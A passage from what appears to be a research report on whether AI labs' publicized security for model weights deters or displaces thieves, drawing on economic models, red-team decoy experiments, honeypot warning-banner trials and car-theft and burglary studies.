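Lab A's gain from credible publicity is fairly robust across these cases. It disappears if the attacker wants Lab A's weights enough to attack despite a 5% chance of success, or if the proof of security makes those weights seem far more valuable. The increase in overall theft is less robust because it requires a thief who makes only one attack, will accept a substitute, and can act before the weaker labs improve their security.

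### Visible and hidden precautions

Economists have noted that private security can help its buyer while harming the neighborhood. Clotfelter (1978), in *Private security and the public safety*, discussed how one victim's reasons for preventing crime can differ from those of victims as a group. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, developed the point in a model of many identical households and many thieves.

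Shavell's model separates precautions that a thief can see before breaking in, such as iron bars on a window, from those a thief can't see, such as a safe inside the house. A precaution can help in three ways:

- It can reduce what a thief takes after getting in. Shavell calls this the theft reduction effect. At an AI lab, the equivalent is a lower chance that an intruder inside the network gets the weights out.
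- It can send the thief to another house, which Shavell calls diversion. This is a form of displacement.
- If many households take it, theft in general pays less, and thieves spend less effort on it. Shavell uses "deterrence" for this overall decline.

Each household spends x dollars on precautions, choosing x to minimize p × s(x) + x, where p is the chance that a thief enters and s(x) is the amount the thief then takes. The household adds precautions until the last dollar spent saves one dollar. What counts as a saving depends on who is deciding and what thieves can see.

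| Who decides | Savings that count |
|---|---|
| One household, hidden precautions | Theft reduction |
| One household, visible precautions | Theft reduction and diversion |
| All households together | Theft reduction and deterrence |

One household's hidden safe has almost no effect on the overall level of attempted theft, so the household ignores deterrence when it decides whether to buy one. Shavell showed that households therefore buy fewer hidden precautions than they would agree on as a group. They buy more visible precautions than hidden ones, because visible ones also divert thieves to other households. They can buy more or fewer visible precautions than the group would choose, depending on whether diversion or deterrence is stronger.

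An example with three identical labs can illustrate both problems. Suppose a thief will attack one of them at random, and the attack costs its victim 12 on average, so each lab expects to lose 4. A visible safeguard costs 3. The first lab to buy one diverts the thief to the others, so it spends 3 to avoid an expected loss of 4. The other two now expect to lose 6 each, so they buy it too, and the thief again chooses among all three at random. If the safeguard only cuts the victim's loss from 12 to 9, each lab pays 3 for it and still expects to lose 3, for a total of 6, which is worse than the original 4. If safeguards at all three labs make the thief give up, each lab pays 3 and loses nothing more, which is better than the original 4.

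If the safeguard is hidden, a lab that buys it alone lowers its expected loss from 4 to 3. That saving of 1 isn't worth the price of 3, so no lab buys it. But if all three bought it and the thief knew that labs in general had it, the thief might give up, and each lab would then avoid an expected loss of 4 by paying 3.

A hidden defense at one lab can also protect labs that don't have it. Suppose an attack on any of three labs costs the attacker 15 and brings in 20 on average. One lab then installs a hidden defense that always stops the attack. If the attacker knows that one of the three has the defense but not which, the average gain falls to 13.3, and no lab is worth attacking. If the defended lab announces its defense, the attacker can avoid it and profit from attacking the other two. The announcement makes that lab no safer and removes its rivals' protection. A later section covers whether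 car thieves and burglars behave this way.

Hidden alarms deter thieves only if thieves know that such alarms exist. Shavell assumed that thieves learn from long experience what protection is typical. Thieves of model weights have had little chance to learn this, since nobody has publicly confirmed a theft. An industry body or a regulator could inform them by confirming that some labs have concealed safeguards, without saying which ones. Naming the labs would let thieves compare them, and the accounts that large labs must post under California's SB 53 might do the same.

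In Shavell's model, households can also make a hidden precaution visible, for example with a car window sticker that names the brand of alarm inside. The sticker diverts thieves only if people without the alarm can't get the sticker, just as an audit is convincing only if a weak lab would fail it.

In Shavell's model, each household is one of many and thieves judge its precautions only roughly, so a little extra protection lowers its risk a little. Shavell explains that if thieves could compare houses perfectly, a house only slightly better protected than the rest would escape theft entirely, so every household would try to stay just ahead of the others. This race could settle only at a level of protection so high that nobody stole anything, and it might never settle, because at that level a household could be better off giving up on precautions. Attackers choosing among a handful of labs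 with a precise public ranking would be closer to this extreme than burglars choosing among houses. Security levels as broad as RAND's would leave labs at the same level looking alike.

Shavell also considered what would be best for society, but his conclusion doesn't suit model weights. He treated theft as a transfer from victim to thief, so the only losses to society are the cost of precautions and the thieves' wasted effort. On that view, victims acting together buy too much protection, because they also pay to prevent transfers, which are not a social loss. But a thief could use stolen weights to harm people outside the labs. Those people would want more protection than the labs would choose even if the labs cooperated, and they gain nothing when a thief moves from one lab to another.

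### A reputation for sharing attack data

A lab can put off some thieves by being known to report attacks. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief*, modeled a thief who has found an unreported flaw in a common piece of software and uses it on one organization after another. Each use may expose the flaw, and once the manufacturer fixes it, the thief can no longer use it on anyone who installs the fix. If all the targets are alike, the flaw is worth

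(chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × punishment) ÷ chance that a use exposes the flaw.

Suppose a thief makes an average profit of 40 per theft. If each use of a flaw has a 10% chance of exposing it, the flaw is worth 400 to the thief. If organizations share what they learn and the chance rises to 20%, the flaw is worth 200. A thief who would have to spend 300 to find such a flaw would look for it in the first case but not in the second. Sharing can therefore protect organizations that the thief has never approached, including the sharer's competitors.

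Sharing data also changes the order in which the thief attacks. Suppose two labs each offer a profit of 40, and an attack exposes the flaw 50% of the time at the lab that shares data but 10% of the time at the lab that stays quiet. The thief expects to earn 76 by attacking the quiet lab first and 60 by attacking the sharing lab first. The thief therefore leaves the sharing lab until last, when the thief may no longer be able to use the flaw.

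With only two labs, this advantage is small. An attack on the quiet lab exposes the flaw just 10% of the time, and otherwise the thief moves on to the sharing lab, with no other targets to save the flaw for. If the thief attacked 20 quiet organizations first, the flaw would still be usable against the sharing lab only about 12% of the time. There are few frontier labs, so a reputation for sharing data deters best when the thief also wants to use the same flaw on many other organizations. An intelligence agency might hesitate to risk a flaw it could also use against foreign ministries, unless it values the weights more.

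Sharing data is also a more useful signal than a slogan because thieves can't infer from it how valuable the weights are. It gives a thief a reason to stay away even from a lab with ordinary defenses. But the thief has to know about it beforehand, so the lab must publicize its policy or have a known record of reporting.

Fisher (2003), in *How Sharing Thwarts Hacks*, reported that security managers feared embarrassment and lawsuits from customers if they disclosed attacks. Karl Keller, the president of a software company, suggested that a neutral body publish the technical details without naming the victim. An anonymous report would still help other defenders find the flaw. To deter attacks on itself, a lab could announce that it takes part in such a scheme while leaving its name off each report.

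Schechter and Smith's argument is weaker for the attackers who probably worry labs most, competitors and insiders. They note that a competitor wants to attack one particular organization and cares less about reusing a flaw on others. The easiest way in may be a mistake in how that organization set up its systems, which is no use anywhere else. An insider usually commits one crime against one employer. Neither attacker loses much if the victim later shares what it learned, though sharing may still help the police catch them.

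### When another lab will do

A thief will switch labs only if another lab's model does the same job. A criminal group that wants a capable model without safeguards, perhaps to write fraudulent messages, could use almost any recent one. A company that wants to avoid the cost of training could also choose among several. For such thieves, frontier labs are close substitutes, so the three-lab example fits fairly well.

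A thief can't easily switch to another lab if they need something only one lab has, such as an unreleased model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, or a model that a particular government depends on and that the thief wants to study for weaknesses. Stealing a competitor's weights also wouldn't help someone who wants to embarrass a particular company. A disgruntled employee may be willing to sell any lab's model for money, but has access to only one.

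A thief may also stay with the same lab and change methods. If strong protection makes the weights too hard to copy, the thief might bribe an employee, or train another model on the answers that the lab's model gives to paying users. A lab that claims to protect its weights well may encourage the switch by showing the thief which route to avoid.

Even a thief who can attack several labs at once has reason to care whether their models are substitutes. Schechter and Smith describe attackers who do this to reach as many victims as possible before anyone can fix the flaw. Each extra victim adds loot but raises the risk of losing everything. Suppose a thief has an 80% chance of getting away with weights worth 100, for an average of 80. Adding a second lab lowers the chance to 70%. If the second model does much the same job and adds only 10 in value, the average falls to 77, so the thief leaves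 that lab alone. If it does something different and adds 90, the average rises to 133, and the thief attacks both.

The cheapest substitute is a model that anyone can download for free. A thief who has one gains only the difference in value by stealing a better one. Suppose the free model is worth 70 to the thief in the three-lab example. Stealing from Labs A, B and C then adds only 30, 20 and 10. At the true chances of success, the average gain is 1.5 from Lab A and 2 from each of the others, less than the attack's cost of 5. The thief downloads the free model and attacks no one, and publicity about the labs' security makes no difference. If the free model were worth only 40, Lab C would still be worth attacking, because stealing its weights would gain the thief 8 on average.

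The best downloadable models are close enough to the best closed ones that many opportunistic thieves probably already have a good free option. Free models are less useful to a thief who wants an advantage over others, such as a state trying to catch up with the leading labs, because everyone else can download them too. Such a state may accept the newest model from any of two or three labs, so strong security at one could still send it to another, but it may also have the resources to attack them all.

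## Experiments in which attackers are told about defenses

In theory, attackers who hear about a defense re-estimate their chance of success and act accordingly. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some recruited people to attack a practice network or website and warned them about its defenses. Others connected honeypots to the internet, waited for real intruders to break in, and showed a warning to a random subset of them. Both kinds of experiment show how a warning changes an attack already under way. They give only indirect evidence about whether a public statement stops an attack from starting, which is what an AI lab would most like to know.

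### A true warning and a bluff

The Tularosa study is the most useful of these experiments for judging a lab's claims, because its attackers were professionals and the researchers told some of them the truth about the defenses and bluffed others. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzes results from 123 red teamers, people whom organizations pay to attack their own systems. Each spent a day alone attacking an identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. The researchers told them to act as a hacking group that already had a foothold, and to learn as much as possible without spoiling later operations.

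The researchers randomly assigned some testers to a network with 50 added decoy machines, which looked ordinary in a scan but could not be broken into. They also randomly chose some testers, with or without decoys, to read one extra sentence in their instructions: "There may be deception on the network." The sentence was a bluff for testers without decoys.

| Group | Testers | Average alerts for one common exploit | Average successes reported | Valuable files copied |
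|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 | 180, by 9 testers |
| No decoys, false warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 | 63, by 4 testers |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 | 60, by 4 testers |
| Decoys, true warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 | 31, by 2 testers |

The exploit was EternalBlue, a well-known way to break into Windows machines that lack a particular security update. Each alert marks an attempt to use it on a real machine.

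The decoys hindered the testers. Testers who faced them set off significantly fewer EternalBlue alerts (p = .014) and reported significantly fewer successes (p = .011) than testers who did not. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the decoys had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below .05. The difference in copied files was just short of significant (p = .055).

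The evidence is weaker that the true warning gave the real machines any further protection. The group with decoys and a true warning set off fewer EternalBlue alerts than the group with neither, at a borderline p-value of .05. Among testers who faced decoys, those who were warned averaged 0.87 of these alerts and those who were not averaged 2.90, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues report that the difference was not significant.

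The warning changed how testers dealt with the decoys. Warned testers first touched a decoy after 11.7 minutes on average, compared with 20.6 minutes for unwarned testers (p = .035). They also aimed exploits at twice as many decoys, 3.4 compared with 1.7 (p = .004). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues concluded that the warned testers were hunting for the deception, and one of them complained of wasting a lot of time looking for it. Such hunting would help a defender who monitors the decoys. Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine.

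Only 11 of the warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned ones. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues took this as a sign that the warned testers had made less progress, but those testers may simply have become suspicious of the decoys. The researchers also tested every pair of groups they had planned to compare and, for lack of space, reported only the significant results. With that many tests, a few borderline results could easily be due to chance.

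The bluff had no statistically significant effect on anything the researchers measured. Bluffed testers set off almost exactly as many EternalBlue alerts as testers who had heard nothing. But the bluffed testers reported fewer successes and copied fewer files, so the bluff may have had an effect that a comparison of 28 people with 35 was too small to confirm. The file counts are especially weak evidence because so few testers copied any.

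A few testers who had been falsely told that the network used deception blamed their failures on it. One reported spending most of the day "going down rabbit holes." Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the simulated network was too tidy for the bluff to work on more people. A real network has faulty settings and unexplained failures that a suspicious intruder could mistake for traps. Their explanation is plausible, and they say pilot studies on a working network support it, but the main experiment didn't test it.

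The bluff probably had little effect because nothing on the network backed it up. The testers heard the warning from the people running the experiment and had little reason to suspect a lie, so the result doesn't confirm the theory that attackers ignore claims a defender could make just as easily if they were false. Testers who faced real decoys kept running into machines that looked vulnerable but resisted every exploit, and the warning gave them an explanation. An intruder inside an AI lab's network could similarly check the lab's public claims against what they found there.

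Only one tester correctly identified any of the decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for fakes, writing, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." A lab that uses decoys, such as fake weight files, could therefore probably say so in general terms without making them useless. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect that revealing more, such as which product a defender uses and where the decoys are, would make decoys less effective.

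### Web attackers who held back

In *Lessons Learned from SunDEW*, Sahin, Hebert and Santana de Oliveira studied a hacking contest for employees of the software company SAP. In one challenge, 98 contestants tried to break into a mock hospital website and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions warned them that the site contained traps and that they would lose points if caught. Setting off a trap moved a contestant, without notice, to a copy of the site where the hidden text was worth half as much.

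The warning seems to have made contestants more careful. Of the 28 who completed the challenge and were then surveyed, 85% reported changing their behavior. Three quarters said they had avoided brute-force guessing, and 60% said they had avoided well-known automated attack tools. Some dropped these precautions when careful methods didn't work. The survey left out the 70 contestants who failed, so it can't show whether the warning made anyone give up.

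The traps also caught fewer people when contestants knew about them. Sahin and colleagues compared how 76 contestants behaved in this challenge and in another web challenge that had no warning. With the warning, 18% set off at least one of the traps that both challenges used, compared with 37% without it (p = .0088). The warning may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers didn't assign it at random, the two websites had different flaws, and only the one with the warning deducted points for getting caught.

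Warned contestants held back, while warned testers in the Tularosa study went looking for the decoys. The penalty for getting caught may explain the difference, since a contestant who hit a trap lost half the points and a Tularosa tester lost nothing. Someone stealing model weights has more to lose than either, because detection could end months of work. If the penalty does explain the difference, a warning would be more likely to make the thief slow and quiet than curious. The lab would then have more time to notice the theft, but the thief would make fewer careless mistakes that could reveal it.

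Of the 28 successful contestants, 19 had set off a trap and taken the text from the copy, but 89% believed they had never been on a fake server. Evidently, people can know that a site has traps and still not recognize one.

An experiment by Shabtai and colleagues, summarized by Sahin and colleagues, is closer to an insider's situation. Participants played bank employees who earned a 10% commission for approving loans properly and 20% for approving them improperly. Some of the loans were fakes, planted to catch improper approvals. Half of the participants knew about the fakes, while the others knew only that the bank might detect improper approvals. Knowing about the fakes had no significant effect on the number of improper approvals. Since everyone knew that detection was possible, the experiment shows only that naming the method added little to a general warning. The punishment was also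 just a lost bonus, much milder than what a researcher caught copying weights would face.

### Warning banners on hacked computers

Contestants and hired testers know they are taking part in an exercise. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two randomized trials on real intruders, using honeypots on a university network in the United States. Each honeypot let an intruder in after a set number of password guesses. Some then displayed a banner threatening legal penalties and saying that the operators monitored the system and might pass evidence to the police. The others displayed no banner.

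The first trial recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502. Intrusions were significantly shorter on computers with a warning banner, but those computers had no fewer intrusions than computers without one, and the banner didn't make intruders leave at once. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime-prevention programs, calls the effect on duration small and rates warning banners "Ineffective".

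Intruders saw the banner only after they had broken in, so it could not have influenced their first intrusion. It could only have discouraged them from returning, and it did not. The unchanged number of intrusions is therefore not evidence that security claims can't keep attackers away. A public claim can reach attackers before they have put any work into an attack, when they lose less by giving up.

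Criminologists distinguish between absolute deterrence, where someone abandons a crime, and restrictive deterrence, where they commit it less often or more cautiously. In a talk summarized in NSI's *Restrictive Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2022), Maimon described restrictive deterrence as the only realistic goal against hackers. A shorter intrusion is better for many victims, but it helps an AI lab only if the intruder leaves before copying the weights.

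The banner shortened repeat intrusions, but by less on computers with faster internet connections. Intruders may have valued these computers more, because a fast connection makes a hacked computer more useful for moving files or attacking other machines. If so, the finding fits the attack rule, and a warning would do even less to deter someone who wanted model weights.

This finding is not very reliable, however. Maimon's *Evidence Based Cyber Security Suggestions and Recommendations for Building Cyber Resiliency* lists the two connection speeds as 128 and 512 kilobits a second, both of which are slow. The researchers also varied memory and disk space, which makes it more likely that one feature would appear to matter by chance. CrimeSolutions reports that the computers' configuration, including bandwidth, made no significant difference, which contradicts the article's own summary.

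### Who responds to a warning, and to which one

Later trials looked at what intruders did after reading a banner. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, showed intruders a shorter message that the system was under continuous surveillance. The trial covered 660 computers and 2,942 intrusions, according to *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers’ Active Engagement* (2015), a summary by START, a research center at the University of Maryland. Computers with the banner averaged 4.48 intrusions each and those without it 4.44, so the banner again did not keep intruders from coming back.

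The banner made some intruders less active. On computers where nobody had typed a command during the first intrusion, intruders typed one during the second 38% of the time with the banner and 47% without it. Where someone had already typed commands, the figures were 67% with the banner and 63% without. A warning seems to work better on people who have not yet started typing commands. This is mildly encouraging for labs, whose public claims can reach attackers before they break in at all. Wilson and colleagues describe the support their results give to deterrence as "modest".

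Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, tested whether the banner's effect depends on how much control the intruder has. The banner made intruders with ordinary accounts less likely to explore the computer or change file permissions, but had no such effect on intruders with administrator accounts, who can do almost anything on a machine. CrimeSolutions reports that 415 of the 553 intrusions in this analysis used administrator accounts. Across all intrusions, the banner had no significant effect. The number of computers and the dates suggest that the paper reanalyzes the second 2014 trial, so it is probably not independent evidence.

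Intruders with administrator accounts are the most dangerous kind for a lab, and they may also have less to fear from monitoring because they have a better chance of switching it off or deleting its records. Maimon, Testa and colleagues (2019) found in *Predictably Deterrable* that clear signs of surveillance made intruders more likely to try to erase their tracks. Maimon's slides report such attempts on 78% of computers with both a surveillance banner and monitoring software, compared with 57% of computers with neither. The intruders were less likely to do this if the warning did not appear again on later visits. A lab that advertises its monitoring should therefore keep the records where an intruder can't reach them.

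The wording of a warning may matter too, but the evidence is inconsistent. *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier analysis by Jones of honeypots at a Chinese university, in which an appeal to intruders' consciences reduced the number of commands they typed, while a legal threat and a vague threat increased it. That increase is the closest the banner trials come to showing that a warning backfired. Howell and colleagues used the same data to test whether warned intruders started by checking the computer for signs of a guardian. Only one of their 36 comparisons was significant, about what chance would produce. They note that some intruders may not have been able to read the messages.

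Intruders may care more about whether someone will act than about being watched. *Examining the crime prevention claims of crime prevention through environmental design* (Fisher, Maimon and Berenblum, 2021) compared several notices in a randomized trial on 100 computers at a Chinese university. Its figures work out to about 1.7 commands per intruding internet address with no notice, 1.5 with a notice about surveillance and 1.1 with a notice that an administrator looked after the computer. Both reductions were statistically significant. A notice that the university owned the computer made no significant difference to the average.

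The administrator notice was also the only one that seemed to make intruders less likely to return. This evidence is weak, because the p-value was .049 in a one-sided test for a decrease and would have been about .10 in a two-sided test.

In another experiment from Maimon's slides, an administrator who appeared to be logged in made a much larger difference than any banner. Computers that seemed to have an administrator logged in averaged 4.3 intrusions, compared with 18.5 for computers with nobody logged in and 23.8 for those that seemed to have an ordinary user logged in. The slides give no significance test, so the exact sizes deserve caution. One possible reason for the difference is that intruders discovered the administrator when they checked who was using the computer. People may trust what they discover more than what a defender tells them, although the researchers had staged this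 evidence too.

### How far a hacked university computer resembles an AI lab

The intruders in the banner trials were real but mostly opportunistic. Such attackers typically scan the internet at random for computers that accept remote logins, then guess passwords until one works. The honeypots held nothing that an intruder would have wanted in particular. A committed attacker has a stronger reason to continue after a warning.

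Some of the intruders may have been programs. Maimon said in *Warning computer hackers shortens their intrusion* (Roberts, 2014) that the attacks came from people sitting at computers, not from networks of hijacked machines. But in the trial by Wilson and colleagues, intruders typed commands in only 1,318 of the 2,942 intrusions, and some of the rest could have been programs checking that a password worked. Programs don't read banners, so the average results may understate how much a warning affects people.

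Neither kind of experiment measured whether defenses displaced attackers to other targets. The Tularosa testers had only one network to attack, and the SunDEW contestants could not earn points by breaking into another website. The honeypot intruders were free to go elsewhere, but the researchers couldn't follow them. A banner that shortened an intrusion may only have sent the intruder to another victim.

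The experiments also provide little evidence about whether attackers infer a target's value from its defenses. None of the warnings described a valuable asset, and the researchers did not ask participants what they thought the target was worth. A warning made the Tularosa testers more curious about the defenses, and they hunted for decoys, but they were already going to spend the day attacking that network. An intelligence agency that reads about a lab's new protections still has to decide whether to attack.

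The Tularosa testers come closest to a state agency in skill, but still fall far short of it. On average, they reported about four years' experience in breaking into networks and rated their ability just under 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. More than half said their usual jobs last a week or longer, while the experiment gave them a day. A state agency could spend months learning to tell decoys from real machines, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect some advanced groups would find a way to do so.

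## Hidden and publicized protection in car theft and burglary

The researchers who put warning banners on honeypots could not see where intruders went after they left. Car thieves and burglars are easier to track, because their victims report the crimes to police and insurers. Economists have used those reports to see where thefts fell and rose after criminals learned of a new protection. Two of the studies concern the same device, which American car owners kept hidden and Ford advertised in Mexico.

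### A hidden device that protects everyone

Lojack is a small radio transmitter that installers hide in one of many possible places in a car, with no sticker to show it's there. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that police recover 95% of stolen cars that have a Lojack, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall, and make arrests three times as often.

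A thief can't tell which cars have Lojack, so buying it doesn't make a thief any less likely to pick the buyer's car. If Lojack prevents thefts at all, it does so for every car in the area. Ayres and Levitt (1998) set out to measure this shared benefit in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*.

Ayres and Levitt had to separate the effect of Lojack on theft from the effect of theft on Lojack. The column *Property Is Theft* explains that people buy more protection where theft is high and that regulators behave differently there too, so a simple comparison could make Lojack look useless or even harmful. The company had to work with the local police in each market, so it expanded slowly, reaching Massachusetts in 1986, South Florida in 1988 and only 12 markets by the end of 1994. This let Ayres and Levitt compare cities that had Lojack with cities that did not.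 *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame teaching slides on the study, describes data on 57 large cities from 1981 to 1994, including each city's economy, policing and age mix, which let them allow for other likely causes of a change in theft.

Car theft fell sharply in central cities where Lojack was available, and less sharply elsewhere in the same states. Boston's rate fell by 50% after Lojack arrived, Newark's by 35% and that of Los Angeles and Long Beach by almost 20%, though these raw figures don't separate Lojack's effect from that of other changes. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three Lojacks in a central city prevented one theft a year. Rates of other crimes barely changed, which makes better policing or a stronger economy a less likely explanation, since either should have reduced those crimes too. It also suggests that car thieves did not switch to burglary.

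Lojack did this while very few cars had it, only about 2% after five years in a market. Someone who steals a single car can more or less ignore a 2% risk, but the risk adds up for a chop shop, which strips many stolen cars for parts. In an example from the Notre Dame slides, 3% of cars have a Lojack. A shop that takes in 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance (1 − 0.97^50) of receiving at least one with a transmitter, and a shop that takes in 100 has a 95% chance. The signal leads the police to the shop as well as to the car. NBER reports that Lojack led to the breakup of 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone.

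Lojack buyers received less than a tenth of the device's total benefit to society. *Property Is Theft* estimates that each device costs about $100 a year and prevents about $1,500 in theft losses, most of which would have fallen on strangers. Ayres and Levitt concluded that too few people buy Lojack, as Shavell's theory of hidden precautions predicts.

### The same device on cars that thieves could recognize

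For several years, Lojack sold only to Ford in Mexico. Ford fitted the device for free to certain new models in certain states, starting with the Windstar minivan in Jalisco in 2001. It added three states in and around Mexico City in 2002, and included nine models from 2003. Ford's dealers publicized the program in the local media, so thieves could learn which models had the device, but they didn't know where in the car to look. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to study how thieves responded.

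Gonzalez-Navarro compared each group of cars with its own past, checking whether thefts departed from the existing trend in each state when Lojack arrived. Comparing protected cars with unprotected ones over the same period would have been misleading, because any thieves who switched to unprotected cars would have raised the theft rate in the comparison group and made Lojack look more effective than it was. The records count a theft even if the police later recovered the car, so a fall in recorded thefts means that thieves took fewer cars.

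| Group of cars | Thefts a year before Lojack | Estimated change | Change in thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lojack models in Lojack states | 247 | −48% | −119 |
| Other models in Lojack states | 3,873 | −8%, not significant | −298, not significant |
| Lojack models in other states | 42 | +52% | +22 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +5%, not significant | +42, not significant |

The 22 extra thefts are 18% of the 119 that Lojack prevented. They were concentrated near the Lojack states. Theft of the Lojack models rose by 156% in the nearest third of the other states, all within about 320 kilometers, while the increases farther away were not significant. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this to the trade in stolen parts. A dealer whose customers want Windstar parts can't substitute parts from another model, but can get a Windstar from the next state.

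The evidence that Lojack caused the 48% fall is good. Before Ford introduced Lojack, thefts of the models it later chose had followed similar trends to thefts of other cars. Ford's executives said they had started the program to sell more cars, not because of thefts. Owners of Lojack cars were as likely as others to buy insurance, which matters because the records cover only insured cars.

The 18% figure is much less certain, since it includes only the displacement that the study could detect. In the Lojack states, a 3% rise in theft of other models would have meant 116 more thefts a year, enough to cancel almost the entire gain. The study estimates that theft of those models fell, but the margin of error includes a 3% rise. An earlier version of the work, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), used records up to 2005 and grouped models differently. It found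 a similar fall of 55% in theft of the protected cars, but also more theft of other models in nearby states, and concluded that displacement was almost total.

The American and Mexican programs differed in coverage as well as publicity. About 2% of cars in an American market had a Lojack, while in Mexico every new car of a participating model had one. But the Mexican program also suggests that thieves can be deterred without being certain that a car is tracked. Ford paid for the first year of tracking, and only 60% of owners then renewed it. Thieves could not tell from outside which owners had renewed. The device reduced theft by 51% in a car's first year and by 44% in its second. Thieves may not have known that many owners had let the service lapse, but if they did, a 60% chance of being tracked deterred them nearly as much as a certainty.

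The Lojack company had its own reason for leaving stickers off cars. Its business was recovering stolen cars, and a thief who knows that a car has a transmitter may try to defeat it. Ford's publicity revealed that the device existed but not where it was, much as a lab can admit to using decoys without saying where they are.

### A newspaper shows burglars who may be armed

*Guns, Privacy, and Crime* (Acquisti and Tucker, 2022) examines a case in which the publicity came from a third party. In December 2008 the *Commercial Appeal*, a Memphis daily newspaper, put a searchable list of Tennessee's handgun carry permit holders on its website. The list gave names and zip codes but no street addresses. It received about five page views a day until February 2009, when a reader linked to it in an online discussion of a shooting at a local shopping center. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun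 lobby group, then campaigned against the list, which received 589,697 page views that month.

An NRA lobbyist said that the list gave criminals a "lighted pathway" to the homes of gun owners, where they could find guns to steal. The newspaper replied that a burglar would be more likely to avoid a house whose owner might be armed. People make the same two predictions about an AI lab's security claims. The NRA also argued that concealed guns protect unarmed people, because criminals can't tell who has one. Lojack worked the same way in American cities. The argument implies that the list would put people without permits in more danger.

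Acquisti and Tucker compared burglaries in 54 zip codes in and around Memphis during the 15 weeks before and the 15 weeks after the publicity began. Zip codes in the top third for permits averaged about 1,330 permits, those in the middle third 533 and those in the bottom third 71. The analysis controlled for lasting differences between zip codes and for weekly changes across the whole area. After the publicity, zip codes in the top third had 1.9 fewer burglaries a week than the trend in the middle third implied, a relative fall of 18% to 20%. Those in the bottom third had 1.4 more than that trend implied. The actual number of burglaries fell in the top and middle thirds and stayed about level in the bottom third, so the relative increase in the bottom third mostly reflects the decline elsewhere.

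Several checks support the idea that burglars were responding to the list:

- Burglaries did not fall significantly in two suburban areas just across the state line, in Mississippi and Arkansas, whose residents the list did not cover. Burglaries there were so rare that Acquisti and Tucker call this result only suggestive.
- Assaults and shootings, which criminals are less likely to plan, did not change significantly.
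- Burglaries had no significant link to permits that the state had issued but the newspaper had not yet posted. The holders of these permits were as likely to be armed as anyone on the list, but burglars could not look them up.

Acquisti and Tucker also looked at Jackson, Mississippi, and St. Louis, Missouri, and found no significant change in either. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the estimated fall in the top third in one of the two cities was 26 burglaries per zip code over the 15 weeks, close to the 29 in Memphis, though the margin of error was so wide that the true change could easily have been zero.

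In Memphis, the fall in the top third is also less robust than the relative rise in the bottom third. The fall is no longer significant when the analysis lets each zip code follow its own trend over time, or when it counts burglaries and permits per dwelling, while the rise remains significant in both cases. Burglaries in the top third had also already shown a smaller relative fall from December, when almost nobody was looking at the list, so something else may have been reducing burglary in those neighborhoods. *Guns, Privacy, and Crime* (Acquisti and Tucker, 2010), an earlier presentation of the research, described the decrease as short-lived and reported no significant displacement, so here too the estimate of displacement changed considerably between versions.

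The NRA's prediction about stolen guns did not come true, but Memphis was a weak test of it. Acquisti and Tucker found no increase in gun thefts in the zip codes with the most permits, but their records contain fewer than 50 gun thefts, and many of the stolen guns were rifles, which don't require a handgun permit. The list also left out street addresses, so a burglar could easily see which neighborhoods were risky but had to do more research to find a particular gun owner's house.

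### When the protection is worth stealing

*The Effects of Gun Prevalence on Burglary* (Cook and Ludwig, 2002) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, finding that burglary tends to be more common where more people own guns.

Guns in homes can both deter and attract burglars. In a 1982 survey of 1,823 state prisoners, 74% agreed that burglars avoid occupied houses partly because they fear being shot. But guns are easy to carry and sell, and one burglar in St. Louis described a gun as "money with a trigger." Cook and Ludwig combined a national survey of crime victims with estimates of gun ownership in each county, based on the share of suicides that involved a firearm. Counties with more guns had more residential burglary, and burglars there were just as likely to choose an occupied home as burglars in counties with fewer guns.

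People might buy guns because burglary is common, which would produce the same pattern, so Cook and Ludwig examined 22 years of police data. Higher gun ownership predicted more burglary later, while more burglary had almost no effect on later gun ownership. They also estimated gun ownership from the share of each state's population that lived in rural areas in 1950, which recent burglaries could not have influenced, and again found no sign that guns reduced burglary. They acknowledge that no method can entirely rule out other explanations.

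Kopel (2003), in *Comment on "The Effects of Gun Prevalence on Burglary"*, called Cook and Ludwig's conclusion somewhat overstated, arguing that their evidence could not prove that guns in America attract more burglary than they deter. The size of the threat to burglars is also unknown. Cook and Ludwig cite two surveys, one implying that 32,000 householders a year use a gun against an intruder and the other implying 503,000. The lower figure is about one in 30 burglaries of occupied homes, and the higher is about half.

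The Memphis result and Cook and Ludwig's can both be right because they concern different changes. Cook and Ludwig studied what happens where there are more guns, while Acquisti and Tucker studied what happens when burglars get better information about where armed people live but the guns stay where they are. In the attack rule, more guns raise both V, the value of what a burglar can take, and c, the risk of the attempt. The Memphis list probably raised c more than V because it pointed to neighborhoods with many trained gun carriers but not to any particular gun. Memphis zip codes with more permits also had more burglaries, as Cook and Ludwig would expect, and that gap only narrowed after the publicity.

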